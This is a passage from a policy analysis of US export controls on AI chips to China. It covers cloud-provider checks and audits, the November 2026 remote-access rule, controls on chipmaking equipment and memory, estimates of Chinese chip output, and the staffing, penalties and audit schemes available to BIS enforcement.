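A cloud company can check who its customers are, much as a chip reseller does. Avellar and Grunewald suggest that it could also compare each large customer's declared use with its line of business. For example, the company would ask why a small biology laboratory used far more computing power than its work seemed to need. They would limit these checks to customers above a threshold of chip-hours per quarter, and either review the threshold regularly or tie it to how much computing power the industry produces each year.

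An audit instead examines the provider. Suppose a cloud company owns 3,000 H100s and its customer records account for 2,200. The other 800 have a combined TPP of 12.7 million, enough to exceed the limit if they all serve one hidden Chinese customer. But they may be broken, idle or in use by the company itself, so the auditor would ask for repair logs, electricity records and bills.

The two methods catch different people:

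| Problem | Identity check by the provider | Audit of the provider |
|---|---|---|
| A customer hides its Chinese parent | Catches it if the ownership records are good | Misses it |
| A customer splits its rentals between providers | Misses it | Catches it only if auditors combine their results |
| A provider leaves a customer out of its records | Misses it | Can catch it |
| A customer trains a language model on exempt chips | Misses it | Could catch it if the auditor examines activity |

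Avellar and Grunewald rate audits of how much computing a provider supplies as moderately effective, more so than line-of-business checks, but relatively invasive. Auditors can use existing billing records, which they can read without seeing a customer's data or models. But nobody yet uses these audits to enforce export controls, and a provider may worry that its customer list will reach competitors.

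Both methods work best for large users. Avellar and Grunewald point out that some of the most worrying uses, such as developing weapons of mass destruction, may not need exceptional amounts of computing power. BIS gives such weapons as a reason for the rule, but a group working on one might never come near 12,000,000 TPP.

### Objections from operators and lawyers

Morrison Foerster singles out the limit and the method of adding up linked sites as issues for industry comment. It also notes that the rule drops the usual exception for foreign-made goods with a minimal share of US content, so a controlled American chip brings the transaction under the rule whatever the server is worth. This is strict but hard to avoid, since the chip is the part BIS wants to control.

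Operators in South-East Asia have a more immediate problem because many of their customers are Chinese. Garcia Herrero estimates that more than 45% of capacity in Malaysia and Thailand has Chinese links. *'Sudden chill amid a boom'* (Mustaffa, 2026) reports that some projects still under construction also depend on Chinese demand. An operator that legally signed a ten-year lease with a Chinese tenant in 2025 now has 90 days to get permission to keep that tenant.

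Some Asian data centres are looking for American customers instead. The head of Liquid Compute, which tracks rental prices, said they were "trying to broker it into the US" (Stan, *B300 rental prices fall as Asia's data centres look for US buyers*, 2026). The price of renting a B300 fell 7%, from $7.72 an hour at the end of October to $7.19 on 24 November, according to The Business Times. Prices may have fallen for other reasons too. If the rule was responsible, its effect so far is modest, which suggests that other customers want much of the capacity.

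The dispute with the most legal risk is over earlier data-centre projects that gave Chinese companies remote access. BIS included statements about the legal status of these projects in the rule, and Morrison Foerster call the statements "significant but contestable". If BIS could treat such deals as violations, operators and chip sellers might face penalties for business they did years ago. Wiley describes the earlier law very differently, writing that US export controls did not bar data centres from providing remote access before this rule.

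Wiley's reading looks stronger for ordinary rentals, because BIS had said the same thing in writing twice. But if a Chinese company secretly owned the chips and used the local operator as a front, the sale needed a licence whatever the 2009 opinion said about cloud computing. BIS could settle much of the argument by saying which of these two kinds of deal it means.

The rule's authorship has also caused unease. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) says that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote it. A fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations said, "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS," according to Stan's *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (2026). That doesn't make the rule invalid, but BIS staff will have to answer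 companies' questions about terms others chose.

### The Remote Access Security Act

Under the November rule, BIS still does not treat renting out a chip through the cloud as an export, but it now controls the export or transfer of the chip to a data centre that will rent it out in a certain way. This lets BIS rely on its existing powers under the 2018 Act. However, those powers concern items that move or change hands, and a court might doubt that they cover a new customer logging in to a server already in place.

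The Act exempts most BIS decisions from the ordinary law on judicial review, so an operator would find it hard to challenge the rule directly. The question could still come up if the government prosecuted an operator for serving a Chinese customer.

The Remote Access Security Act would give BIS explicit power to regulate remote access that threatens national security or foreign policy. BIS could require a license for the service itself, without having to show that a chip had been transferred or put to a new use. Mike Lawler introduced the House version and Dave McCormick the Senate version, and Congress was still considering the bill in July 2026, according to Avellar and Grunewald.

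Explicit power to control remote use would matter most for chips inside the United States. The November control applies to exports and to transfers within foreign countries, so it does not appear to cover a Chinese company that rents from a data centre in Virginia, as ByteDance did from Oracle. American officials could inspect that data centre far more easily than one in Malaysia. If Asian operators lose their Chinese tenants, some of those tenants may try to rent in America.

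The bill would also increase the risk for cloud companies, because BIS could use the power to control much more than large clusters of AI chips. Congress could limit that risk by writing a minimum amount of computing power into the law. But it would then have to amend the law whenever the number became outdated, while BIS can change a limit in its own rules almost at once.

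## Chipmaking machines, memory and home-grown substitutes

Smuggling an H200 or renting one in Malaysia is worth the trouble only while China cannot make enough good chips of its own. If Huawei could supply every Chinese data centre at a reasonable price, the checks on foundries, resellers and cloud companies would serve little purpose. The United States and its allies therefore also restrict what China needs to make AI chips.

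### The inputs and who supplies them

| Input | Main foreign suppliers | Chinese suppliers | Position for Chinese buyers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extreme ultraviolet lithography | ASML | None in production | No sales |
| Immersion lithography | ASML, Nikon | Early machines | Newest models barred, some older ones allowed |
| Etching and deposition machines | Applied Materials, Lam Research, Tokyo Electron | Naura, AMEC | Advanced types restricted |
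| Design software | Synopsys, Cadence, Siemens EDA | Empyrean | Tools for the newest transistors restricted |
| High-bandwidth memory (HBM) | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | CXMT | Restricted when sold separately |

A lithography machine uses light to project a circuit pattern onto a silicon wafer, and shorter wavelengths print finer patterns. ASML, a Dutch company, is the only maker of extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines, which use light with a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres. The Dutch government has never let ASML ship one to China.

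SMIC, China's most advanced foundry, relies on deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines that use light with a wavelength of 193 nanometres. The best of these, called immersion machines, sharpen the image with a film of water between the lens and the wafer. SMIC makes 7-nanometre chips by splitting a layer's pattern into several exposures. Each extra exposure takes machine time and has to line up almost perfectly with the others, so SMIC gets fewer chips from each machine and has to throw more of them away.

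China is closer to self-sufficiency in the machines that deposit thin films on the wafer and etch them away. ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* describes Chinese versions as at or near the level needed for advanced chips, although they may be slower and China could not quickly build enough to replace its foreign ones. Losing ASML's lithography machines would hurt China much more.

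Design software is harder to control because a company that already has a working copy can keep using it, at least until it needs an update for a newer factory process. Since 2022 BIS has restricted the tools for designing gate-all-around transistors, the newest type. In 2025 it imposed a much broader licence requirement but dropped it after about five weeks.

### The December 2024 rules

On 2 December 2024 BIS added controls on 24 types of chipmaking equipment and three types of software, and put 140 organisations on the Entity List, including many Chinese toolmakers. It also extended the foreign direct product rule to foreign-made machines that contain a chip made with US technology, as nearly all modern machines do. But BIS exempted equipment from 33 countries, including Japan and the Netherlands, the two most important foreign suppliers. It expected them to run comparable controls.

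For HBM, BIS used a measure similar to performance density. A memory stack needs a licence if its bandwidth exceeds 2 gigabytes per second for each square millimetre. A typical HBM3 stack moves 819 gigabytes a second and covers about 110 square millimetres, so its density is about 7.4. BIS set the limit low enough to cover all the HBM then in production. The rule applies to SK Hynix and Samsung as well as Micron, because the Korean companies use American technology.

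Chinese companies had plenty of warning before the memory controls took effect. Reuters reported in August 2024 that Huawei, Baidu and others were stockpiling Samsung's HBM, and when BIS issued the rule in December, it gave sellers until the end of the month to comply. The chip research firm SemiAnalysis later estimated that Huawei had obtained 13 million stacks, enough for about 1.6 million of its Ascend 910C processors, which use eight each.

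Chinese chipmakers also bought machines while they could. Investigators for the House committee on China found that Chinese companies spent $38 billion with the five largest toolmakers in 2024, 66% more than in 2022. Some of this spending was ordinary expansion, because China was also building factories for older kinds of chips. China accounted for 36% of ASML's sales in 2024, but ASML expects that share to be about 20% in 2026 (Zhang, 2026, *ASML calls US restrictions on DUV sales to China counterproductive*).

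Unlike a stockpile of memory, which runs out, a lithography machine can make chips for decades if maintained. Export controls can affect the machines already in China only by restricting parts and servicing.

### Parts and servicing

American toolmakers have not been allowed to service equipment in China's advanced chip factories since October 2022, but Dutch and Japanese companies still can. ASML and Tokyo Electron keep engineers at their customers' factories full time to calibrate machines, replace worn parts and deal with breakdowns. According to ChinaTalk, some experts think the machines would all stop working within a year without this help.

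That seems too pessimistic about China's chances. ChinaTalk points out that most of the engineers are Chinese employees or subcontractors, who could keep fixing the same machines for a new employer. The Chinese memory maker YMTC lost its American support staff in late 2022 and went on to produce more advanced chips, although it still had Dutch and Japanese help.

Parts are probably a bigger problem. An immersion machine periodically needs a new laser light source, usually from Cymer, which ASML owns, or Gigaphoton in Japan. Beijing RSLaser might be able to supply a substitute, and unauthorised copies of many parts are already on the market. A factory could also take parts from one machine to keep another running. It would lose capacity gradually, and outsiders would struggle to tell how much.

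### Korean factories in China

Samsung and SK Hynix make a large share of their memory chips in China, at plants in Xi'an, Wuxi and Dalian. From October 2023 they had standing authorisations to import most American equipment without applying for a licence each time. In August 2025 BIS announced that it would withdraw these at the end of the year. It said it would license what the plants needed to keep running but not what they needed to expand or upgrade.

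BIS expected this to produce 1,000 more licence applications a year. It then simplified the arrangement by approving each company's equipment imports for 2026 in a single annual licence. BIS now sees what the companies plan to import and can change its terms every year, which it could not easily do with a standing authorisation.

But companies order machines well over a year ahead, so they can't be sure that they will have permission when the machines arrive. If BIS uses the annual review to make difficult demands, the companies will have a reason to try Chinese machines. That would give Chinese toolmakers two of the most demanding customers in the industry.

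### The MATCH Act

The defence bill released on 8 December 2026 includes the MATCH Act, which is meant to bring Dutch and Japanese controls into line with American ones. The bill would also ban exports of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months, according to The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026). Hours before the bill's release, IO+'s *U.S. law affecting ASML may be postponed until 2027* (2026) reported that Senator Ruben Gallego considered the MATCH Act too broad and thought it might have to wait until the new year.

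Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official quoted by Shepardson and Freifeld, says the version in the defence bill is weaker than the original but would still ban the use of US technology in exports of several critical tools that China can now buy.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170* (2026), a committee text from April, some of whose terms may have changed since, would give US officials 90 days to list the "key chokepoint" machines and parts. Allies that make them would have to require licences for sales anywhere in China and refuse applications by default. They would also have to refuse by default applications to send almost any equipment or component to a Chinese toolmaker or a Chinese-owned factory that makes advanced chips, and require licences for servicing there.

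Under this text, a machine is a chokepoint if China does not make it in high volume with capabilities comparable to the market leader's. A few excellent prototypes would not be enough to lift the control. But machines on the text's minimum list, which includes the equipment already subject to a presumption of denial, would stay controlled even if Chinese companies learned to make them in large numbers.

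Allies would have 240 days to comply, and the commerce secretary could extend this once by up to 60 days. If the act became law in December 2026, the deadline would fall in August 2027, or as late as October with the extension. The United States would then impose the controls on any ally that had not adopted them. It could claim authority over machines because they contain American technology, restrict the use of American components, or withdraw the exemptions that Japan and the Netherlands now have. If the ally later adopted matching controls, US officials could lift the American ones, but they would have to restore them within 60 days of finding that the ally had weakened its own.

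The sponsors originally wanted a 150-day deadline and named five Chinese companies whose factories would all be covered: CXMT, Hua Hong, Huawei, SMIC and YMTC, according to a summary from the Office of Senator Ricketts (2026). The April text refers instead to an older law that names only SMIC, CXMT and YMTC, but would still cover Huawei or Hua Hong factories that make advanced chips. Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip Commerce of chip export discretion* also describes a concession on cryogenic etching machines, but the concession has limited effect because BIS already restricts these machines for advanced factories.

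The longer deadline gives Chinese companies more time to stockpile. Officials could use the 60-day extension only if they told Congress what they had done to prevent stockpiling, but no such condition applies to the first 240 days, when most of the buying would probably happen. An interim limit on shipments from the day the act became law would be a better defence.

The April text exempts existing foreign-owned factories in China, so Samsung and SK Hynix could keep theirs running. It also expires after five years, so the act would be nearly permanent, as ChinaTalk describes it, only if Congress kept renewing it.

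### How many AI chips China makes

Huawei does not publish its output, and outside estimates vary widely. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year. Three months later Bloomberg reported that Huawei planned to make about 600,000 Ascend 910Cs in 2026 and up to 1.6 million dies for the whole Ascend range.

More recent evidence suggests that Huawei is growing quickly but cannot meet demand. DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 Ascend 950DTs in Inner Mongolia, according to The Straits Times' *Huawei set to unveil China’s best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* (2026). If each chip performs 55% to 75% below an H100, as Garcia Herrero estimates, the site would have the computing power of 40,000 to 72,000 H100s. Huawei has also raised the 950DT's price by 60%, blaming tight component supply. Peddie (2026), in *Huawei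 pulls Ascend roadmap forward again*, reports that the company has moved up the training version of its next chip, the Ascend 960, by nine months but admits that supply cannot keep up.

SMIC's output depends partly on its yield, the share of dies that work. The Financial Times reported in February 2025 that the yield for Huawei's AI chips had risen to nearly 40%, from about 20% a year earlier. A standard wafer has room for about 80 dies of the size used in the 910C, so a 40% yield gives about 32 working dies. At that rate, making 1.6 million working dies a year would take about 50,000 wafers, or about 4,200 a month.

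Outside estimates put SMIC's advanced capacity at tens of thousands of wafers a month, and SMIC was reportedly planning to double its 7-nanometre capacity in 2026. Phone processors and other chips take up much of the advanced capacity, but SMIC could probably make 1.6 million AI dies a year if Huawei gave them priority. Huawei's earlier output is a poor guide to what SMIC can make, because Huawei also used dies made by TSMC.

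Memory looks like a tighter limit than processor dies. In September 2025 SemiAnalysis forecast that CXMT, China's largest maker of ordinary computer memory, would produce about two million HBM stacks in 2026. That is enough for only 250,000 of Huawei's 910C chips, whereas 1.6 million dies would be enough for 800,000, at two dies each. CXMT was then preparing to make HBM3, which SK Hynix had been mass-producing since 2022.

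Huawei may have eased the shortage by designing its own memory for the Ascend 950 range, but it has disclosed little about how much it can make. The company did not say which components caused its price rise, though memory is an obvious candidate. If memory is the cause, the December 2024 rule is now limiting Chinese output, about two years after it took effect. The rule would have limited output much sooner without the stockpile.

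### China's computing power compared with America's

Epoch AI's figures imply that China had about 1.9 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, of which about 660,000 were smuggled. In January 2026 Epoch estimated the world total at more than 15 million, based on chipmakers' revenue, prices and shipments. China's share would then be about an eighth.

Epoch reached a similar result in 2025 by a different method. It collected public reports on about 500 large AI computing clusters and found that the United States had about 75% of their combined performance and China about 15%. The survey covered only 10% to 20% of the world's capacity and could easily have missed Chinese clusters whose owners did not disclose them. If the US share of the world total was also roughly 75%, the United States had about 11 million H100-equivalents, six times as many as China.

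Like Epoch's smuggling estimates, both methods leave out chips that Chinese companies rent abroad and count only arithmetic performance.

The gap in new production is much larger. In December 2025 McGuire, by then at the Council on Foreign Relations, estimated that Huawei would produce 5% as much total computing power as Nvidia in 2025, 4% in 2026 and 2% in 2027. He multiplied the number of chips Huawei might make by their published performance. The percentage falls because he expects Nvidia's output to grow faster. McGuire favours strict controls, and his forecast depends on how well SMIC and CXMT do, but Huawei's output would have to be several times higher to change the overall conclusion.

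### Do the controls speed up Chinese substitution?

ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, argued in October 2026 that the MATCH Act would speed up China's development of competing technology. ASML has a financial stake in the matter, as JPMorgan estimates that the act could cut its revenue by 10% and its earnings per share by about 12% (Pascoe, 2026, *JP Morgan analysts say US law will cut ASML revenue by 10%*). In the worst case, ASML could also lose up to half of what it earns from servicing existing immersion machines.

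Dassen's argument is still plausible. A factory manager who can buy a proven foreign machine has little reason to risk production on an untested Chinese one. Once the foreign machine is unavailable, the Chinese toolmaker gets a paying customer whose engineers will tell it what goes wrong.

If the controls had greatly sped up this process, Chinese toolmakers should have grown faster after 2022, but revenue at Naura, the largest, doesn't show a sudden jump after October 2022. It rose from 4.1 billion yuan in 2019 to 9.7 billion in 2021, or about 54% a year, and then to 29.8 billion in 2024, or about 46% a year. The comparison is imperfect because the United States had already restricted Huawei in 2019 and SMIC in 2020, and because a larger company finds it harder to keep up the same growth rate.

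Beijing also pushes chipmakers to buy Chinese machines even where foreign ones are still available. Reuters reported in December 2025 that the government was requiring chipmakers to buy at least half of the equipment for new capacity from Chinese suppliers. Easier access to ASML's machines would not remove that requirement.

Lithography has been much harder to replace. Reuters also reported that month that a laboratory in Shenzhen had built a prototype EUV machine, which could generate EUV light but had not yet made a working chip. The government was aiming for working chips by 2028, but people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic. The Dutch government began blocking exports of EUV machines to China in 2019, which gave Chinese engineers strong reasons to build their own. If they succeed in 2030, the ban will have lasted 11 years.

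Sales of AI chips seem at first to support the critics. Huawei's Eric Xu said the company's Ascend chips now outsell Nvidia's in China, according to ServerNews' *Глава Huawei* (2026). Hart's *China AI Chips Sales Surge 2000% as Huawei Leads Shift* (2026) reports that Biren, a smaller rival, had revenue of $183.9 million in the first half of 2026, almost 2,000% more than a year earlier. Nvidia has clearly lost much of a valuable market.

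But Beijing was holding back imports of H200s that BIS had already approved, so the US controls explain only part of that loss. Market share also doesn't measure how many chips China has. Huawei could have 60% of the market while its customers are short of computing power, and Huawei's 60% price rise suggests that they are.

The case that scarcity holds Chinese laboratories back is stronger. The Straits Times reports that leading Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, still train their models largely on Nvidia chips and use Chinese ones mostly to run them. Black-market prices also support this case. In January 2026 Justin Lin, then the technical head of Alibaba's Qwen models, put the chance of a Chinese company overtaking the American leaders within three to five years at 20% or less. His reason was that American companies could devote huge amounts of computing power to research, while his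 team used most of its computing power to serve customers.

The controls probably speed up substitution somewhat, especially for machines that China can nearly make already, but they also keep its computing power scarce in the meantime. Whether that is a good trade depends on when AI will matter most. Someone who thinks it will be in the next five years will accept a stronger Chinese chip industry in the 2030s in exchange for a shortage now. If the contest is expected to last decades, keeping ASML and Nvidia in the Chinese market may seem better, although Beijing's preference for domestic suppliers makes that harder.

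### What the gap between models shows

Epoch AI calculated in January 2026 that Chinese models had trailed the American frontier by an average of seven months since 2023, with gaps of four to 14 months. Critics of the controls can reasonably ask how much a lead of a few months matters.

A large shortage of computing power need not produce a long delay, however. Suppose bigger clusters and better methods together make the leading laboratories' training runs ten times as effective every year. A laboratory that knows the same methods but has less computing power will be behind by:

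delay in years = log(shortage) ÷ log(10)

With a sixth of the computing power, it trails by about 9.4 months. With a twelfth, it trails by about 13 months, so halving its computing power adds less than four months. This is a rough illustration, because a country's total computing power is weak evidence of the size of any one company's training runs. But it shows that a seven-month gap is compatible with a severe shortage.

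The gap also can't show what would have happened without the controls. Chinese companies have trained models on smuggled chips, rented chips and chips they bought lawfully before the limits changed, and some have trained their models on the answers of American ones. A larger gap wouldn't prove that the controls worked either, since American companies also spend more and started earlier.

Benchmarks mostly compare the best model each side has released. They don't measure how many customers a company can serve, how many AI agents it can operate at once or how many experiments its researchers can run, all of which depend directly on how many chips it has. Huawei's shortages and price rises are better evidence on those questions than benchmark scores.

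## Enforcement staff, auditors and penalties

BIS has about 300 enforcement positions to cover AI chips, chipmaking machines and thousands of other products. The November 2026 rule, like most proposals for tighter checks, gives enforcement staff more reports to read and more sites to visit.

### Budget and staff

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS FY2026 Congressional Budget Submission* (2025) asked for $303 million and 830 positions. Congress granted about $235 million, going by the House Appropriations Committee's *Fiscal Year 2027 Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Bill*. For fiscal 2027, which began in October 2026, BIS wants $450 million. Most of the increase would go to its enforcement unit, according to testimony by Kessler (2026), in *FY27 BIS Budget*:

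| | Fiscal 2026 | Requested for 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Whole bureau | $235 million | $450 million |
| Enforcement unit | $122 million | $301 million |
| Enforcement positions | 299 | 669 |
| Enforcement officials abroad | 25 | 65 |

The new staff would include 290 agents, 57 people to develop leads and prosecute cases, and 38 engineers who could also testify in criminal trials, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS Looks to Significantly Expand Enforcement in FY 2027*.

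Congress has not yet settled the amount. The House committee's bill provides the full $450 million. The Senate version, released on 12 November, provides BIS with $414.2 million, according to the Senate Appropriations Committee's summary, *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027* (2026). Meanwhile, a stopgap law holds agencies at current funding levels until 11 December, according to KFBK News Radio's *Trump Signs Stopgap Bill To Avert Government Shutdown* (2026). BIS has therefore had to start applying the November rule at last year's funding level.

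Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, told Congress that new agents would pay for themselves through fines. Roll Call's *Lutnick urges boost for trade enforcement at BIS* (2026) puts the cost of the 290 agents and 23 support specialists at nearly $152 million, or about $485,000 each. The claim is plausible, since Kessler says BIS penalties rose from $16 million in 2024 to $324 million in 2025. But a few big cases dominate such totals, and the fines go to the Treasury, so Congress still has to fund the agents. Judging agents by the fines they bring in would also encourage them to pursue large, solvent companies rather than smugglers with no assets to seize.

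It is also unclear how many people BIS needs. Its funding roughly doubled between 2013 and 2024, but GAO found the bureau had no long-term workforce plan. Much of the recent increase went to the Russia controls and a new office for technology supply chains.

### End-use checks

In an end-use check, an American official visits a foreign buyer, either before a shipment to see whether the buyer is genuine or afterwards to see whether the goods are there. BIS does about 1,500 of these checks a year for all the products it controls, according to Onni Aarne and Erich Grunewald in *Export Auditors as Market-Powered Export Enforcement* (March 2026). They add that a single export control officer covered all of South-East Asia and Australasia. At three visits a week, that officer would need nine months to visit each of Malaysia's 117 approved data-centre projects once.

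The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security’s Enforcement Efforts* (2026) counted 642 post-shipment checks for 9.35 million exports to China and Hong Kong between fiscal 2020 and 2024, or about one for every 14,600 exports. This ratio overstates the problem because most of those exports were nothing like AI chips.

Of the 642 checks BIS did select, the auditors found 99 still open after months or years, and nobody had carried out 23 of them. Managers learned this only from the audit. The case system cannot alert supervisors to overdue checks, so someone has to open each record to find them. BIS plans to overhaul its computer systems and doesn't intend to add alerts to the current case system.

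An earlier audit, of the Russia and Belarus controls, found similar problems. Specialists searched millions of shipping records by hand and tracked suspicious ones in spreadsheets. Most of those interviewed did not know about or use the main guide to choosing targets, according to the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security’s Enforcement* (2026). In 111 of the 157 checks the auditors examined, the case system lacked shipping records or other supporting evidence. BIS took as long as 706 days to add some buyers it could not verify to its internal watch list, a delay it blamed on the workload after Russia invaded Ukraine. More staff would help with that workload, but 370 new people using the same manual methods would still miss a lot.

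### Civil and criminal penalties

Peters (2026), the enforcement chief at BIS, told Congress in *Strengthening Export Control Enforcement* that the bureau investigates both civil and criminal cases. The bureau can impose civil penalties itself, but only the Justice Department can prosecute.

Civil liability is usually strict, so BIS doesn't have to prove the seller knew it was breaking a rule. The maximum civil penalty for each violation is $300,000, adjusted for inflation, or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. BIS can also take away a company's right to export. Only wilful violations are crimes, and each carries a fine of up to $1 million and, for individuals, up to 20 years in prison.

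If a Texas company ships an H200 to Shanghai without a licence because an employee misread the control list, it has committed a civil violation but probably not a crime. If it instead lawfully sells the chip to a reseller who sends it to Shanghai, the company is liable only if it knew or had reason to know of the reseller's plan.

The November licence requirement for Malaysia and four other countries also makes violations easier to prove. Before it, BIS usually had to show what a seller knew about a Malaysian buyer's intentions. Now an unlicensed shipment to that buyer is itself a violation, unless the buyer qualifies for the exemption for American-owned companies.

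Applied Materials, which makes chipmaking machines, received the largest recent penalty in the chip industry. In February 2026 it agreed to pay about $252 million for illegally exporting equipment to China, the second-highest penalty in the history of the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), according to the bureau's *Applied Materials to Pay $252 Million Penalty to BIS* (2026). This was the legal maximum, twice the transactions' value of about $126 million, according to Arnold & Porter's *BIS Announces $252.5 Million Settlement With Applied Materials* (2026). Kessler also cites penalties of $95 million for Cadence, over design software, and $36 million for Bosch, over microelectronics and car software that went to a company on the Entity List.

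The $252 million penalty equals a little over three days' sales for Applied Materials. The settlement also includes a three-year ban on exporting, which BIS suspended on condition that the company pays and completes two internal audits, according to Mondaq's *Export Enforcement Update*. The ban would hurt the company far more than the fine, because it sells mostly abroad. But BIS would find it hard to impose the ban without hurting American chipmaking, and the government has backed down before. In 2018 BIS imposed a similar ban on the Chinese telecoms company ZTE, which had to stop its main operations, and the government lifted the ban within three months.

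### When a penalty deters

Take the fictional reseller in Singapore with the $77 million server order from Lanta Compute. Suppose it knowingly sends the servers to China and gains half their value, $38.5 million. If BIS catches it, the reseller loses that gain and pays the maximum penalty of $154 million. With a probability *p* of getting caught, it breaks even when:

(1 − *p*) × 38.5 = *p* × 154

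The reseller's expected penalty exceeds its expected gain if the chance of BIS catching it is above 20%. That threshold rises to 25% if the reseller keeps the $38.5 million even when caught.

The result depends heavily on the profit margin and on how close BIS comes to the maximum penalty. Assuming again that a seller loses its gain when caught, the break-even points are:

| Seller's gain, as a share of the deal | Penalty of twice the deal | Penalty equal to the deal |
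|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2.4% | 4.8% |
| 50% | 20% | 33% |
| 100% | 33% | 50% |

A distributor on ordinary margins therefore has good reason to be careful even if BIS rarely catches anyone. But a smuggler selling at twice the manufacturer's price, the top of the range that Epoch AI reports, would be deterred only by about a one-in-three chance of being caught and penalized. Epoch assumed that about a quarter of chip smuggling is detected, and some of those cases never lead to a penalty.

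Delay weakens the deterrent further. The inspector general's office says BIS generally takes four to five years to investigate and close a case. At an interest rate of 10%, a $154 million penalty paid five years from now is equivalent to about $96 million today. To deter a reseller that keeps its profit in the meantime, the chance of punishment would need to be 40%, up from 25% without the delay.

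The calculation also leaves out prison, which probably worries a company's managers more than a fine that shareholders will pay, and the loss of access to Nvidia's products, which would ruin many resellers. It also leaves out the higher risk of getting caught when smuggling repeatedly. With a 5% chance of discovery per shipment, someone who sends ten has a 40% chance of being caught at least once, and the records may then expose the other nine.

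Other sellers can disappear. If the Singaporean reseller has $2 million in the bank and an owner who can move to China, BIS could collect little of a $154 million penalty. Ruei-Tsang Chang, one of the three men first charged in the Super Micro case, is a fugitive, and so is Shuwei Shao, whom prosecutors added in December 2026. Raising the maximum penalty wouldn't help against such people, so BIS has to stop the shipment or punish someone who can't disappear, such as the supplier.

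### Private auditors

Aarne and Grunewald want importers of AI chips to hire private, BIS-accredited auditors. The auditors could be accounting firms, inspection companies such as SGS and TÜV, or chip manufacturers. They would visit data centres at random, count servers and examine a few closely. BIS would approve each auditor's plan and could penalise a firm that failed to follow it. BIS could make audits a condition of a licence, or let importers who hire an auditor skip the licence.

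One estimate is that 70 inspections a month for every million chips would give a 95% chance of detecting the diversion of a randomly chosen chip within six months. That is 840 inspections a year per million chips, more than half the number BIS now does for all products. On Epoch's figures, the equivalent of very roughly 1.5 million H100s are outside both the United States and China, so BIS would have to use most of its current inspections on AI chips.

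Small sites have a lower chance of being visited than the average. If auditors choose sites strictly in proportion to the number of chips they hold, a data centre with 616 H200s, as many as Lanta's hall can power, has only about a 23% chance of a visit in six months. A front company could exploit this by spreading its purchases over several such sites. Requiring a visit to every new buyer soon after delivery would help, though it would cost more.

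Aarne and Grunewald estimate that inspections would cost $2.5 million a year per million chips, or 0.005% of the purchase price, and call this an upper bound. That is about $3,000 an inspection, which seems low for sending someone abroad who is qualified to recognise a fake server. But even at ten times that cost, the importer would pay only 0.05% of the purchase price. BIS would need six to 14 staff to run the programme.

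The bigger problem is that the importer chooses and pays the auditor. Importers, especially dishonest ones, may avoid an auditor known for finding missing chips. Arthur Andersen approved Enron's accounts while earning more from Enron in consulting fees than in audit fees. After Enron collapsed, Congress restricted such consulting and created a board to inspect auditors. TÜV SÜD's Brazilian subsidiary certified the Brumadinho mining dam as stable a few months before it collapsed in 2019 and killed about 270 people. TÜV SÜD denies legal responsibility.

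A randomised trial in the Indian state of Gujarat provides good evidence on how to reduce this conflict. Factories there used to choose and pay their own pollution auditors, who reported that 7% of plants broke the limit on particles when the true figure was 59%. In the trial, the economist Esther Duflo and colleagues assigned some auditors to plants at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had their measurements checked by repeat tests. These auditors were 80% less likely to falsely pass a plant, and the plants they audited cut their pollution. BIS could copy all three features. It should probably also bar manufacturers from auditing their own customers, since Nvidia would then be looking for reasons to stop selling to its own buyers.

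Auditors also need to see the chips. NYU's *Trust, But Verify…Therein Lies the Rub* (2024) points out that end-use certificates are essentially a buyer's statements about itself, so reviewing the paperwork alone would do little to catch a smuggler who lied on it.

### Rewards for informants

Smuggling thousands of servers takes drivers, warehouse workers and bookkeepers, and any of them could report it. In *A Whistleblower Incentive Program to Enforce U.S. Export Controls*, Grunewald (2025) proposes paying those who do, as the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US financial markets regulator, does. The SEC gives informants 10% to 30% of the money collected when penalties exceed $1 million. At those rates, someone who exposed the Applied Materials exports could have received between $25 million and $76 million.

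The violator pays the reward, so the scheme costs taxpayers little beyond the staff to run it. It also reaches places American inspectors cannot go. An anonymous tip prompted the Singapore police investigation described earlier, apparently without a reward.

But an informant who earns a percentage of the penalty has a reason to let a small violation grow, or to bypass the company's own compliance staff. The SEC reduces awards for unreasonable delay and can raise them for people who reported internally first. It also has to handle a large number of tips, nearly 25,000 in fiscal 2024, more than half of them from two people. BIS would have to sort through its own tips with the case system the auditors criticised.

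A percentage-based reward also pays nothing when the smuggler has no assets. BIS could instead offer fixed rewards for information that leads to recovered chips. It could fund them from its larger settlements if Congress let it keep some of that money.

### Reporting suspicious orders

Avellar and Grunewald propose an online platform that would hold inspection records, shipping documents and customer checks, with language models doing much of the reviewing. BIS would pay to build it, and companies would pay to prepare their filings. BIS might send other sellers only a warning about a buyer, so that rivals don't see each other's customer lists. US banks already have legal protection when they share information about suspected money laundering, and Avellar and Grunewald suggest similar protection for cloud companies.

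A 2024 CSIS proposal would require certain sellers and logistics companies to earn a compliance certificate and send BIS monthly reports on suspicious consignments, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Export Enforcement Should Focus on Preapprovals, Not Blacklists, Researcher Says* (2024). Sellers would bear the cost and might also lose the sale, so they would have a reason not to find anything suspicious.

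American drug distributors have long had a similar duty to report suspicious opioid orders. McKesson, one of the largest, filled more than 1.6 million orders for controlled drugs in Colorado between 2008 and 2013 and reported 16 as suspicious. It paid $150 million in 2017 to settle claims over such failures across the country. Banks, by contrast, report too much because they fear punishment for missing something. They file more than four million suspicious-activity reports a year, far more than investigators can follow up.

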